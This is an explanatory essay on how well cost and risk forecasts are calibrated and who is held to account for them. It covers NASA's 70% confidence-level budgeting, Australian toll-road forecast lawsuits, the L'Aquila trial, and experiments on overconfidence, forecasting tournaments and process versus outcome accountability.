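NASA experimented with probabilistic estimates in the 1960s but gave them up in 1967 because it decided they did not improve accuracy enough to justify their cost. It returned to them in the 2000s after decades of overruns. Since 2009 it has required a joint cost and schedule confidence level for projects expected to cost more than $250 million over their lifetime. Teams do the analysis after they have a preliminary design and before they start building. *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, explains the method and examines the first 22 projects to use it.

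A project team starts with a schedule of every task left before the system goes into operation. It assigns a cost to each task, separating costs that grow with time, such as wages, from those that do not, such as materials. It then gives optimistic, pessimistic and most likely values. The team also lists specific risks, each with a probability and an effect, such as a 20% chance that an instrument fails a test and needs four more months.

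A computer draws a value at random from each range, decides at random which of the listed risks occur, and adds everything up to get one possible cost and finishing date. It repeats this thousands of times, and the team looks for a budget and a date such that 70% of the simulated projects stay within both. Many pairs satisfy this condition, because a later date allows a smaller budget.

Meeting both a cost target and a schedule target is harder than meeting either one. If the two were independent, a project would need about an 84% chance of meeting each to have a 70% chance of meeting both, since 0.84 × 0.84 is roughly 0.7. In practice delays raise costs, so projects tend to miss both targets together, and the chance of meeting each is somewhere between 70% and 84%. If NASA's estimates are well calibrated, at most 30% of projects should exceed their budgets.

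The team must also decide how strongly the costs of its tasks are correlated, which can matter more than any single estimate. Take 100 tasks that each cost $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $3 million. If the costs are independent, savings on some tasks offset overruns on others, so the total has a standard deviation of $30 million and the 70% budget is about $1.02 billion. If the costs all rise and fall together, the same task estimates give a standard deviation of $300 million and a 70% budget of about $1.16 billion.

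NASA splits the money much as Norway does. It budgets at the 70% confidence level, gives the project at least the 50% amount, and holds the rest above the project level. Senior officials can approve exceptions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the rules for cost overruns in *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026). NASA must report to congressional committees when a project's development costs are likely to exceed the baseline, its official commitment, by 15% or more. Above 30%, Congress must reauthorize the project and NASA must set a new baseline (known as rebaselining).

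### NASA's record since 2009

NASA OIG found in 2015 that ten projects with the analysis had launched. Four came in under budget, one met its budget and five exceeded it, but only two by more than 10%. In the decade before the rule, 17 of 20 projects overran, and average cost growth was 53%.

NASA OIG was cautious about crediting the new method. Most of the ten projects were smaller and simpler than those still in development. The managers of MAVEN, a Mars orbiter that came in 17% under budget, attributed their success to stable leadership, mature technology and an early grasp of the risks.

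Three of the ten projects had the analysis only when NASA set new baselines for them, after much of the bad news was already known. In 2006 NASA expected to spend $969 million developing the Mars Science Laboratory. After the project missed its 2009 launch date, NASA set a new baseline of $1.72 billion. The final development cost was $1.77 billion, 3% above the new baseline and 83% above the old one.

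The results for larger projects have been worse. In 2011 NASA rebaselined the James Webb Space Telescope at a lifetime cost of $8.8 billion and a launch date of October 2018. GAO found that the schedule behind the analysis included 46 activities that each lasted between 500 and more than 1,000 days. The critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finishing date, consisted of six general support activities lasting 2,238 days each. A simulation built on such long activities can reveal very little about which technical problem will delay the launch.

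In 2018 a senior NASA official told Congress that performance had "significantly improved" under the policy, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) article *As Overruns Mount, Science Committee Delves into NASA Program Management*. AIP reports that in the same month NASA postponed Webb's launch to March 2021 and said the telescope would exceed its $8 billion cap on development costs by $800 million. NASA completed a new confidence-level analysis in October 2019, after GAO had recommended one.

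The averages for NASA's major projects depend heavily on a few expensive ones. GAO's *NASA Acquisition Management* put average cost growth in 2014 at 3%, excluding Webb. GAO (2019) reported average cost growth of 27.6% and an average launch delay of 13 months, the longest it had recorded. The averages also depend on how many projects are new, because projects seldom overrun in the first year after their baseline is set.

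GAO's *NASA: Assessments of Major Projects* (2025) avoids that problem by covering 53 projects since 2009 that had finished development or reached its last phase. Thirty kept their overruns below 15%, and the other 23 overran by at least that much. If every budget had really had a 70% chance of being enough, no more than about 16 projects should have overrun at all. This is only a rough test, because some projects probably received their budgets before the rule, but the result is much less favorable than that of the first ten launches.

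Three projects in Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, accounted for almost half of the 53 projects' overspending. One was the Orion crew capsule, which carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. By then it was three years late and about $3.5 billion over its development baseline of $6.8 billion, according to GAO (2026). IMAP, a probe that studies the edge of the solar system, launched three months early and $22 million under budget. Counting overruns weights the two projects equally, though Orion's overrun was more than 150 times as large as IMAP's saving.

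### Checking the percentages

The table compares the number of projects that exceeded their budgets with the number expected if the stated percentages were right. The last column gives the probability of at least as many overruns as occurred if those percentages were right, treating the projects as independent.

| Projects | Stated chance of staying within budget | Expected over | Actually over | Probability by luck |
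|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 Norwegian state projects | 85% | 6 | 8 | 24% |
| 22 reviewed Norwegian roads | 85% | 3.3 | 6 | 10% |
| 10 NASA projects launched by 2015 | at least 70% | 3 at most | 5 | at most 15% |
| 7 of those 10, without the rebaselined ones | at least 70% | 2.1 at most | 4 | at most 13% |

None of these results is strong evidence of poor calibration. For Norway, the evidence is weaker than the table implies, because parliament's frame is the P85 minus the reduction list, so slightly more than 15% of projects should exceed it if the estimates are well calibrated. But every row shows more overruns than expected, though the rows overlap and so are not four separate tests. Norway's stated percentages look roughly right, perhaps a little optimistic, while NASA's look doubtful once the larger projects are included.

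A firmer conclusion about Norway would require more finished projects. An auditor would need about 90 to have a four in five chance of telling a true P85 from a figure that is really a P75. The scheme took 13 years to produce a published count of 40 projects.

### Other ways to finish within budget

An agency that is blamed for overruns but never for surpluses has a reason to pad its P85. If padding were widespread, fewer than 15% of projects would exceed their frame, which was not the case in either Norwegian count. Individual projects may still be padded. One reviewed road cost 47% less than the frame parliament had set, but that could be due to padding or good luck.

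Agencies can also stay within budget by building less. Norway's reduction list makes this an official option, and a road that loses a rest area to save money counts as a success just as one built to the full plan does. NASA twice cut the scope of its Global Precipitation Measurement mission and moved the launch from July 2013 to February 2014. The mission finished 7% under budget according to NASA OIG's table, but that budget was for the reduced version.

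Evaluations that count only finished projects leave out the ones in most trouble. By 2015, ten NASA projects had launched and twelve were still in development, two of which already had serious problems. NASA had raised the development budget of ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice sheets, by 37%, and was rebaselining SGSS, a ground communications system. Cancelled projects are also missing, because they never get a final cost. In 2026 NASA cancelled an upgraded version of its Moon rocket that was heading for an overrun of $229 million, and GAO will leave it out of future totals.

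### Who supplies the probabilities

NASA OIG examined nine of the 22 analyses in depth and found serious weaknesses in five. These weaknesses rarely came from arithmetic errors. The ICESat-2 team listed 49 risks but underestimated the effect of delays to its laser instrument by about $120 million. It got its ranges by interviewing colleagues, few of whom understood what "uncertainty" meant in this kind of analysis. The project's independent review board offered figures on past overruns from similar missions, but the team decided not to rely on them.

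The analysis for the Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that measures carbon dioxide, left out the risk of trouble with its rocket, although the project's managers knew about that risk. The satellite replaced one lost in 2009 when a Taurus XL rocket failed, and NASA planned to launch the replacement on another Taurus XL. In 2011 a Taurus XL failed again with a different satellite aboard, and NASA had to switch rockets. The change raised the project's lifetime cost from $350 million to $468 million.

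These faults are to be expected when a project team estimates its own risks. The American transport budgets that Park studied, which came from similar simulations, also fell short more often than they should have. NASA's rule doesn't require teams to compare the result with the outcomes of earlier projects, although NASA OIG recommended that it require historical data.

NASA OIG found that several teams had settled on a cost and then chosen a confidence level to match it, when they should have based the budget on the analysis. SGSS's managers believed their budget should stay close to their original estimate of about $300 million, but the contract eventually rose to $850 million.

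A review board is supposed to catch this, but its technical members spent between a couple of hours and several days on a model and saw only the final inputs. A team that disliked its first result could lower a few probabilities and rerun the simulation, and the software would keep no record of the change. NASA OIG recommended adding a log of such changes. NASA declined, but offered to work with the software companies on other features for checking inputs. Norway's consultants must produce their own estimate, so an agency that skews its figures risks having a different number presented alongside them before parliament votes.

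## Lawsuits and prosecutions over forecasts in Australia and Italy

Investors in Australian toll roads sued the traffic forecasters, and Italian prosecutors charged six scientists and an official with manslaughter for reassuring the public before an earthquake. When a large NASA project exceeds the budget set at 70% confidence, the agency has to explain the overrun to Congress, but nobody sues the people who ran the simulation.

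### Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel

Clem7 is a 6.8-kilometre toll road that passes under the Brisbane River. To help pay for it, the company RiverCity Motorway raised about A$700 million from investors in 2006 and borrowed A$1.4 billion. Its offer document contained a traffic forecast by the Australian arm of AECOM, an American engineering firm.

RiverCity's tunnel opened in March 2010. *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads* (Harvey, 2019) puts daily traffic at 21,000 vehicles in the first month, against a forecast of 60,000, and at 26,000 in the twelfth, against a forecast of 95,000. RiverCity had cut the toll for cars from a planned $4.28 to $2, according to New Matilda's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads* (2016), but traffic stayed below the forecasts. The company went into receivership in February 2011. The tunnel had cost A$3 billion to build and sold for A$618 million in 2013, according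 to InfraPPP's *AECOM settles lawsuit over Australian toll road*.

RiverCity's receivers, one of its lenders and a group of 696 investors sued AECOM. The investors relied on a law that makes experts liable for misleading material they have agreed to include in an offer document. Leaving out bad news that would matter to a reasonable investor can also break this law. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2015), the investors' main claim was that AECOM had no reasonable grounds for its forecast. They also said AECOM should have disclosed both that its earlier forecast for Brisbane City Council was about half as high and that up to A$1 million of its A$2.5 million fee depended on RiverCity winning the contract.

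AECOM prepared two forecasts for RiverCity, a "base" case for shareholders and a lower one for the banks. Only the base case appeared in the offer document. In November 2005, an AECOM employee asked colleagues to tell one of the project's sponsors that the firm considered the low case "the most realistic scenario". In July 2006, two weeks after the date of the offer document, a senior AECOM forecaster wrote that the forecast might rest on 20 key assumptions. He had seen each one pushed to the highest-revenue end of its plausible range, and he thought it was unlikely that all of them would turn out that way. The judge quoted both emails in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016), a Federal Court of Australia decision.

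If each of 20 assumptions raises a forecast by 5%, together they multiply it by about 2.7. An expert witness could defend each one separately, and the forecast would still be far too high.

AECOM denied believing that its forecast was unlikely to come true or that the low case was more realistic. It said the manager who approved the published forecast considered the base case the most appropriate. The judge said the July email might have more than one meaning. A trial would also have had to decide whose beliefs counted as the company's.

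There was no trial. AECOM settled with the receivers and the lender in July 2015 for US$205 million, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* in an AECOM quarterly filing. The investors, who had put in roughly A$155 million, settled for A$121 million in 2016, about three months before their hearing was due to begin. The Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016) shows that A$19.2 million of the settlement went on legal costs, and a company that had funded the case also took a commission. According to AECOM's *Form 8-K* (2016), the parties settled without admission.

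So no court decided whether AECOM had reasonable grounds for its forecast, or whether investors who had never read it could recover their losses. The judge thought there might be many such investors, and that professional investors might have given the forecast little weight. The investors argued that a realistic forecast would have stopped the project, so there would have been nothing for anyone to buy. The judge said he lacked the evidence to assess that argument even roughly.

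### Lane Cove and Airport Link

Sydney's Lane Cove Tunnel opened in March 2007, and in its early years it carried roughly half the traffic its forecasters had expected. Saulwick (2012) blamed "wildly optimistic traffic forecasts" for the tunnel's receivership at the start of 2010. AMP Capital Investors had put A$80 million of pension savings into the project. According to an article republished by BPC Law, in 2009 it sued the two consultancies behind the forecasts, Parsons Brinckerhoff and Booz Allen Hamilton, alleging that the forecasts were misleading.

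The construction magazine ENR reports that Parsons Brinckerhoff settled in 2016 for $121 million. The Clem7 investors received the same amount that year, so ENR may have confused the two cases. A settlement of any size would have left undecided whether the forecasters had reasonable grounds for their forecasts and how far a professional fund manager was entitled to rely on them.

Airport Link, another Brisbane tunnel, opened in 2012. The engineering firm Arup had forecast its traffic for the owner, BrisConnections. According to Veitch Lister Consulting's *Incorrect Reporting by Australian Financial Review*, BrisConnections' advisers expected 195,000 vehicles per weekday once drivers had got used to the road, while Veitch Lister's own forecast was 54,000. In November 2012 the tunnel carried 59,352.

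Veitch Lister had an interest in this comparison, since it had made the rival forecast and the other side in the lawsuit later hired its founder as an expert witness. The comparison also depends on how quickly drivers take to a new road. Four months after the road opened, Veitch Lister calculated that its own forecast was 25% too high if traffic was expected to grow at the rate BrisConnections had assumed, but only 1.7% too high if it was expected to grow as it had on a Sydney motorway. The forecast of 195,000 was far too high under either assumption.

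BrisConnections collapsed seven months after its tunnel opened, and its receivers sued Arup for about A$2.2 billion, alleging that Arup's forecasts were misleading and negligent. In *BrisConnections Finance Pty Limited (Receivers and Managers Appointed) v Arup Pty Limited* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia judge described two questions for the expert witnesses: whether Arup had reasonable grounds for its forecasts, and whether a competent forecaster acting reasonably would have produced the same figures. The receivers' main expert report on these questions was 998 pages long.

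The trial began in October 2017. Under cross-examination, Arup's former lead forecaster agreed that the model had treated the toll route as cheaper because drivers paid the toll electronically. He also agreed that this was "totally and utterly absurd", according to Global Construction Review's *Arup settles Australian lawsuit over “utterly absurd” traffic forecasts*. Arup settled within weeks for an undisclosed sum, reportedly more than A$100 million. According to press accounts that ENR summarizes, the receivers accepted because they feared that a judgment would bankrupt Arup and leave them with less. The judge had ruled on whether the expert report was admissible, but not whether it was right.

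### How far Clem7 was from the ordinary error

Toll-road forecasts are usually too high. Robert Bain, a forecasting consultant, and colleagues compared forecasts with first-year traffic on 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. Harvey summarizes the results: traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, and by the fifth year the average had risen only to 80%. (Bain later worked for the claimants in several forecasting lawsuits, as he disclosed in Bain (2015), in *Ethics and advocacy in forecasting revisited*, but the study came first.)

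Clem7's traffic after a year was 27% of the forecast, almost two standard deviations below Bain's average. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, about 3% of toll roads would do as badly. The usual bias explains about a third of the shortfall, since it would have reduced traffic from the forecast 95,000 vehicles a day to about 73,000, and actual traffic was 26,000. Bad luck, the 20 assumptions or both could explain the rest.

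Bidding can turn honest errors into a bias, so Bain's average doesn't prove that forecasters lie. Four teams bid for Lane Cove. Suppose each team's forecast is unbiased but typically off by 25% in either direction. The highest of the four will be about 26% too high on average, and the team that holds it can offer the government the best terms. Investors then see the winner's forecast.

Some standard methods also overestimate the tolls drivers will pay. Goodwin (2014), in *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts?*, recalls warning with David Hensher in 2004 that forecasters were mishandling the value drivers place on saving time. That value varies widely among drivers and its distribution is skewed, which biases estimates of how much they will pay. Goodwin says the error would go unnoticed for many years on an untolled road.

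### What a court can test

Because honest forecasts can miss by this much, the size of a miss can't establish liability. Australian law asks about the day of the forecast instead. A statement about the future is misleading if the person making it had no reasonable grounds for it at the time, even if it later comes true by luck, and a reasonable forecast is lawful even if it fails badly. (American law gives more protection to companies whose projections carry adequate warnings.)

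Errors of method are the easiest faults to prove. For example, paying electronically does not make a toll cheaper, and anyone can see that without knowing how many vehicles used Airport Link. Errors of judgement are harder to prove. Raymond Tillman, a former forecasting executive, told ENR that a cleverer analyst could have claimed, "possibly successfully", that only his judgement was flawed. Claimants would then need evidence of what the forecaster knew and left out. The Clem7 investors had some such evidence: the low case that only the banks saw, the earlier council forecast and the two emails.

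None of this evidence depends on the outcome. But the toll-road investors sued only after losing their money, because until then they had no loss to claim and no reason to demand the emails.

Courts sometimes rule on forecasts. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Crowley v Worley Limited (No 2)* (2023), a judge examined whether an engineering company had a reasonable basis for its announced earnings expectations and found that it had broken the law. But he rejected the shareholders' main account of what would have happened had the company complied, which they needed to prove their loss. The reasonable-basis test also applies to predictions of dates. The same court's *United Petroleum Pty Ltd v Perth Airport Pty Ltd (No 2)* (May 2026) treated statements about when the airline Qantas would move terminals as claims about the future, not merely as expressions of an expectation.

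### After the settlements

The clearest change was in which firms were willing to make the forecasts. AECOM announced in 2015 that it would stop forecasting traffic and revenue for toll-road owners and operators in Australia, according to New Matilda. WSP, which had bought Parsons Brinckerhoff, told ENR that its American business did not make such forecasts for outside investors. ENR believed that Arup still offered them. Arup's former lead forecaster went to work for Transurban, which bought all three tunnels.

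An honest firm might also leave the market. AECOM's fee was A$2.5 million, and the two Clem7 settlements totaled roughly A$400 million, though other defendants may have paid part of the second. If 3% of toll-road forecasts miss as badly as Clem7's through no fault of the forecaster, and each miss led to settlements of that size, the expected cost would be about A$12 million per forecast. The firm would have to raise its fee several times over or find someone else to carry the risk.

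Insurers may have paid AECOM's US$205 million settlement, which the company reported had no material effect on its results. The Federal Court of Australia heard that it had no material effect on the Australian subsidiary's results either, and the judge remarked that the subsidiary's parent or an insurer might have absorbed the cost. If an insurer paid, the penalty reached AECOM only through later premiums. An executive at another design firm asked ENR whether traffic forecasts were becoming uninsurable.

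Firms can also limit their liability by contract. Arup said it had been led to believe that its liability for Airport Link would be capped at A$10 million, and the dispute over who had told it this brought Macquarie Bank into the case, according to Banking Day's *Brisconnections hangs over Macquarie Bank*. A$10 million is less than half a percent of what the receivers claimed.

There is much less evidence that forecasts improved. Tillman thought the lawsuits had made people more critical of traffic forecasts sooner, but that this would have happened anyway. Australia has built few comparable toll roads since, and because Bain found a spread of 26 percentage points, it would take hundreds of roads to detect a change of only a few points. BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, suggested changing the contracts so that governments share the traffic risk in a road's early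 years. That would reduce investors' losses when a forecast fails, but it would also give them less reason to check the forecast.

### The L'Aquila trial

On 6 April 2009, after months of small tremors, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Six days earlier, experts from the commission that advises Italy's civil protection department on major risks had met in the city. The department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that the scientific community saw no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed when the reporter suggested a glass of wine.

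Seismologists don't accept that small tremors make a large one less likely in this way. At the meeting, one of them had said that a major earthquake was improbable in the short term but could not be ruled out. That may well have been calibrated. If one in a hundred swarms of tremors precedes a disaster, it is correct to call a disaster "improbable" during every swarm, including the one that ends in disaster, and wrong to say during any of them that there is "no danger".

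Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. Families in L'Aquila had a custom of leaving their houses after a tremor, and the prosecutors argued that the official reassurance persuaded some of them to stay inside on the night of the earthquake. Many people abroad mistook this for a trial for failing to predict an earthquake, and thousands of scientists signed a letter of protest.

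In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He linked the reassurance to 29 of the deaths. In his written reasons, he accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake but faulted the experts for assessing the risk superficially. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers. It held De Bernardinis alone responsible for the reassurance, but cut his sentence to two years and suspended it. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence in November 2015.

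The courts ultimately punished the statement that misrepresented the science and spared the people who had said something defensible in a closed meeting. But this took three years, and by then experts had already reacted to the first verdict. The day after that verdict, Luciano Maiani, the physicist who chaired the risk commission, and other senior members announced their resignations, saying they could not work calmly under such conditions. The resignations were partly a protest, so they are weak evidence of how willing Italian scientists were to advise the government five years later.

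Experts who stay may practise defensive forecasting, overstating a risk to avoid blame. An adviser who faces prison for a missed earthquake but only embarrassment for a false alarm has reason to warn at almost any probability. In early 2013, thousands of people in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, spent a night outdoors after officials passed on a warning of further tremors, and no damaging one followed. The officials may have feared prosecution, or they may have been sensibly cautious because the area had just had a strong tremor. One false alarm is not enough evidence to tell which.

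### Should forecasters face penalties?

Flyvbjerg has long argued that planners and forecasters who consistently and foreseeably produce deceptive forecasts should face professional and financial penalties, and occasionally criminal ones. He compares bad planning to malpractice in medicine or law. He would also make private lenders risk their own money without a government guarantee, so that someone with something to lose examines the figures before construction starts.

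The usual objection to penalties is that they lead forecasters to stay silent or pad their forecasts. AECOM's withdrawal and the Italian resignations are examples of silence. There is less evidence of padding, though lopsided penalties should encourage it. The objection is strongest against penalties for being wrong, which fall on careful forecasters as well as careless ones. It is weaker against a penalty for hiding a lower forecast, because a firm can avoid that penalty by publishing both forecasts.

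The word "consistently" in Flyvbjerg's proposal gives honest forecasters some protection, but it would make the proposal slow to use. If a firm forecasts one toll road a year and each road takes several years to build, a pattern might take a decade or more to emerge. The documents in the Clem7 case, by contrast, concerned a single forecast.

Penalizing only forecasters also leaves their clients free to keep asking for high numbers. AECOM alleged that the project's sponsors directed it to use the most favourable plausible assumptions and refused to let it publish the low case. Goodwin quotes Denis Johnson, a former AECOM director, who argued that a high forecast is not the adviser's fault if the developer wants optimistic assumptions. Goodwin asked how anyone's appetite for risk could justify assuming a future they do not believe in.

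Johnson has a point about forecasts that only the client sees, because the client knows which assumptions it requested. Investors who read the forecast in an offer document don't know this, so they will take the figure as the adviser's own opinion. Goodwin proposed a professional code that would bind both clients and consultants, but wondered which institution would be willing to write it.

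## Experiments on stated ranges, scoring and accountability

We can't tell from the toll-road lawsuits whether penalties improve forecasts, because the forecasters who faced penalties weren't chosen at random. Psychologists have run randomized experiments with milder incentives. They have asked for ranges in different ways, trained only some forecasters, and graded some on their reasoning and others on their results.

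### How often a stated range contains the answer

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked people questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Each person gave a low and a high figure and was supposed to be, for example, 80% sure that the answer lay between them. The ranges contained the answer far less often than that. Inconsistent widths caused some of the shortfall, but the main cause was that the ranges were too narrow overall, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range cut to 40% of its proper width will contain the answer about 39% of the time.

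Expertise doesn't reduce overconfidence in stated ranges. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates: What does expertise buy you?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about both the computing industry and that university, so each group was expert on one subject. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts were about as overconfident as novices.

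For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used a survey that had asked chief financial officers every quarter for ten years what the American stock market would return over the next year. The executives gave a worst case and a best case, which marked the ends of an 80% interval. Only 36% of more than 13,300 intervals contained the actual return. (The figure was 33% in a 2010 version of the paper, which had fewer responses.)

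The number of intervals exaggerates the strength of this evidence. Everyone who answered in a given quarter was forecasting the same return, and one-year returns that start three months apart overlap, so the survey really covers about ten separate years, one of which included the 2008 crash. But the ranges were also too narrow in calmer periods, according to McGraw Hill's *Overconfident CFOs*. It puts the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of actual returns at 42.2%, against 14.5% for the executives' ranges. (McGraw Hill describes the 14.5% as a distance from the forecast, but the 36% hit rate fits a total width of about that size much better.)

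These executives had no obvious reason to misstate their views of a market they didn't control, so their narrow ranges were probably sincere. Those who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms' prospects, and overconfidence about one's own firm matters more for cost forecasts.

Sincere people may give narrow ranges because they don't allow enough for their own ignorance, even when they are aware of it. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (2023), Soll, Palley and colleagues asked questions such as how long a randomly chosen full-time worker in Philadelphia spends commuting. A good answer has to allow for both the differences between commuters and the forecaster's ignorance of those differences. People's answers were about as spread out as the real figures, which would have been right for someone who had the census data, but they knew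 they didn't have it.

*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a blog post written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, offers a more charitable explanation. It argues that people sacrifice accuracy to be informative, as when a dinner guest promises to arrive at about 5:30 instead of between 5 and 8. This may well describe ordinary conversation, but a treasury that takes "80%" literally still needs ranges that contain the outcome 80% of the time.

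### Getting people to widen their ranges

How a researcher asks for a range affects how often it contains the answer. Instead of asking for one 80% range, the researcher can ask separately for a figure that the forecaster is 90% sure is too low and one they are 90% sure is too high. Logically, the two methods should give the same range, since each bound leaves out 10%. But *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) reports that Soll and Klayman found people less overconfident when they gave separate bounds. Mandelkern and his co-author cite an experiment in which single ranges contained the answer 39% of the time and separately stated bounds 57%. Soll and Klayman suggested that thinking about each bound in turn brings more evidence to mind. Separate questions don't guarantee good calibration, though, since the finance chiefs were poorly calibrated even though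 they gave worst and best cases separately.

Haran developed a method that divides all the possible values into bins and asks for a probability for each. Someone forecasting the cost of a training run would have to assign a probability to "more than $1 billion", even if it was zero. The method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. In another procedure, experts give a low figure, a high figure and a best guess, then say how confident they are that the range contains the true value. *How To Survey Confidence* cites a study of this procedure in which 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time.

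Feedback also improved calibration in several studies cited in *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), whereas simply telling people about their biases was the least effective remedy.

Ranges could be stretched by a fixed factor, much as British transport planners raise cost estimates by a fixed percentage, but the right factor depends on how the forecaster arrived at the range. If errors follow a bell curve, 80% ranges with a 39% hit rate need to be 2.5 times as wide, those with a 57% hit rate 1.6 times, and those with a 68% hit rate 1.3 times. The psychologist Jonathan Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), doubted that any mathematical correction would work consistently, but thought some psychological techniques might help a lot.

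### The intelligence tournaments

Soll and Klayman found much less overconfidence when people chose between two possible answers than when they gave ranges. The largest forecasting experiments used questions of the first kind. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, sponsored tournaments in which five university-based teams competed to forecast political and economic events. One team, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, ran experiments on its own volunteers.

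*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers scored the forecasts with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, where always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Volunteers who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy. The only reward for accuracy was a place on a leader board.

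The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without about 45 minutes of training in probability. They also took the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. The table gives average second-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
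|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in teams generally improved forecasts more than training did, but forecasting closer to a question's close helped more than either. Untrained people working alone did about as well in a question's last week as superforecasters did in its first. Forecasters were well calibrated overall, with the largest errors in their most extreme forecasts. When they claimed certainty early on, they were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% near the end.

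The superforecasters' success was more than luck, because they did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as a lucky group would have. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also reports that forecasters' skill was surprisingly consistent over time. But the researchers put all the top performers in elite teams, so there was no comparison group to show how much being in those teams helped. The superforecasters also worked harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with about 1.5 for everyone else.

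In the 2016 paper on training, Chang and colleagues followed the volunteers for all four years and found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. Taking part in an earlier year did not by itself improve scores. Trained forecasters did best when they reported using comparison classes, the same outside view that British transport planners take. This correlation may not be causal, since forecasters may have used comparison classes mostly on questions with an obvious historical record.

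*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* re-analyses the tournament data with a statistical model that estimates each forecaster's underlying ability. Once the model controls for other variables, the benefits of training and teams shrink, disappear or in some cases reverse. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so their scores could easily have reflected more than ability. However, Mellers and colleagues had checked for timing and the number of updates and still found the benefits. Also, if training works partly by getting people to update more often, a model that controls for updating will understate the benefit of training. The tournaments therefore support training less firmly than the original papers suggested. They also provide little evidence about feedback, because the first two years had no comparison group that went without scores.

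### Grading the reasoning or the result

Many psychologists have favoured judging people on how they make decisions rather than on the outcomes. In laboratory studies, people held accountable for outcomes sometimes thought less carefully or stuck with failing choices. Outcomes also depend on luck. In September 2011 the tournament asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained individuals, so grading on that question alone would have penalized the better method.

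*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two approaches over the ten months of the tournament's fourth year. The 1,850 volunteers received the same training and were randomly assigned to be judged on process, on outcomes, or on both equally.

Forecasters judged on process received a monthly score out of 100. Half of it measured behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating frequently and linking to sources. The forecasters knew the general approach but not the formula. The other half came from fellow forecasters. About eleven of them rated the usefulness of each explanation without seeing the probability attached to it. Forecasters judged on outcomes received their Brier scores as questions resolved, about three times a month. The hybrid group received both kinds of score.

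The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster would score 0.28 by always giving the right answer a 63% chance, and 0.33 by always giving it 59%. The gap is modest but too large to attribute to chance, and it widened over the life of each question. The differences between groups were smaller when forecasters were scored individually. Forecasters judged on outcomes did no better than the others on early questions but did better on later ones, which is consistent with learning from their scores.

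Another group, which was not accountable for anything, scored 0.41. The researchers acknowledge that this group was not well matched with the others, so its score is weak evidence that any accountability is better than none. They recruited the group separately, through press coverage, and gave it neither training nor feedback. The missing training probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters judged on outcomes scored 0.27.

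The main comparison has a weakness too. Forecasters judged on process learned how each question turned out, but they didn't see a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The outcome group may have done better because its members had to answer for their accuracy, or because they got more precise feedback on it. An enforcer who wanted better forecasts could publish scores in either case, but would need to threaten consequences only if accountability explained the difference.

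Judging people on process made their explanations more persuasive. These explanations led readers to change a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of the changes improved accuracy, whichever group had written the explanation. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive as the process group, and its individual forecasters were about as accurate as those judged on outcomes. The hybrid therefore looks like the best of the three for an agency whose staff need to learn from one another, though Chang and colleagues concede that a better process score might have changed the ranking.

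### Fixed words for likelihood

American intelligence analysts already work under written rules about process. Before the 2003 invasion, intelligence estimates stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but it had none. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame the agencies for false alarms and for missed threats. They propose measuring accuracy instead.

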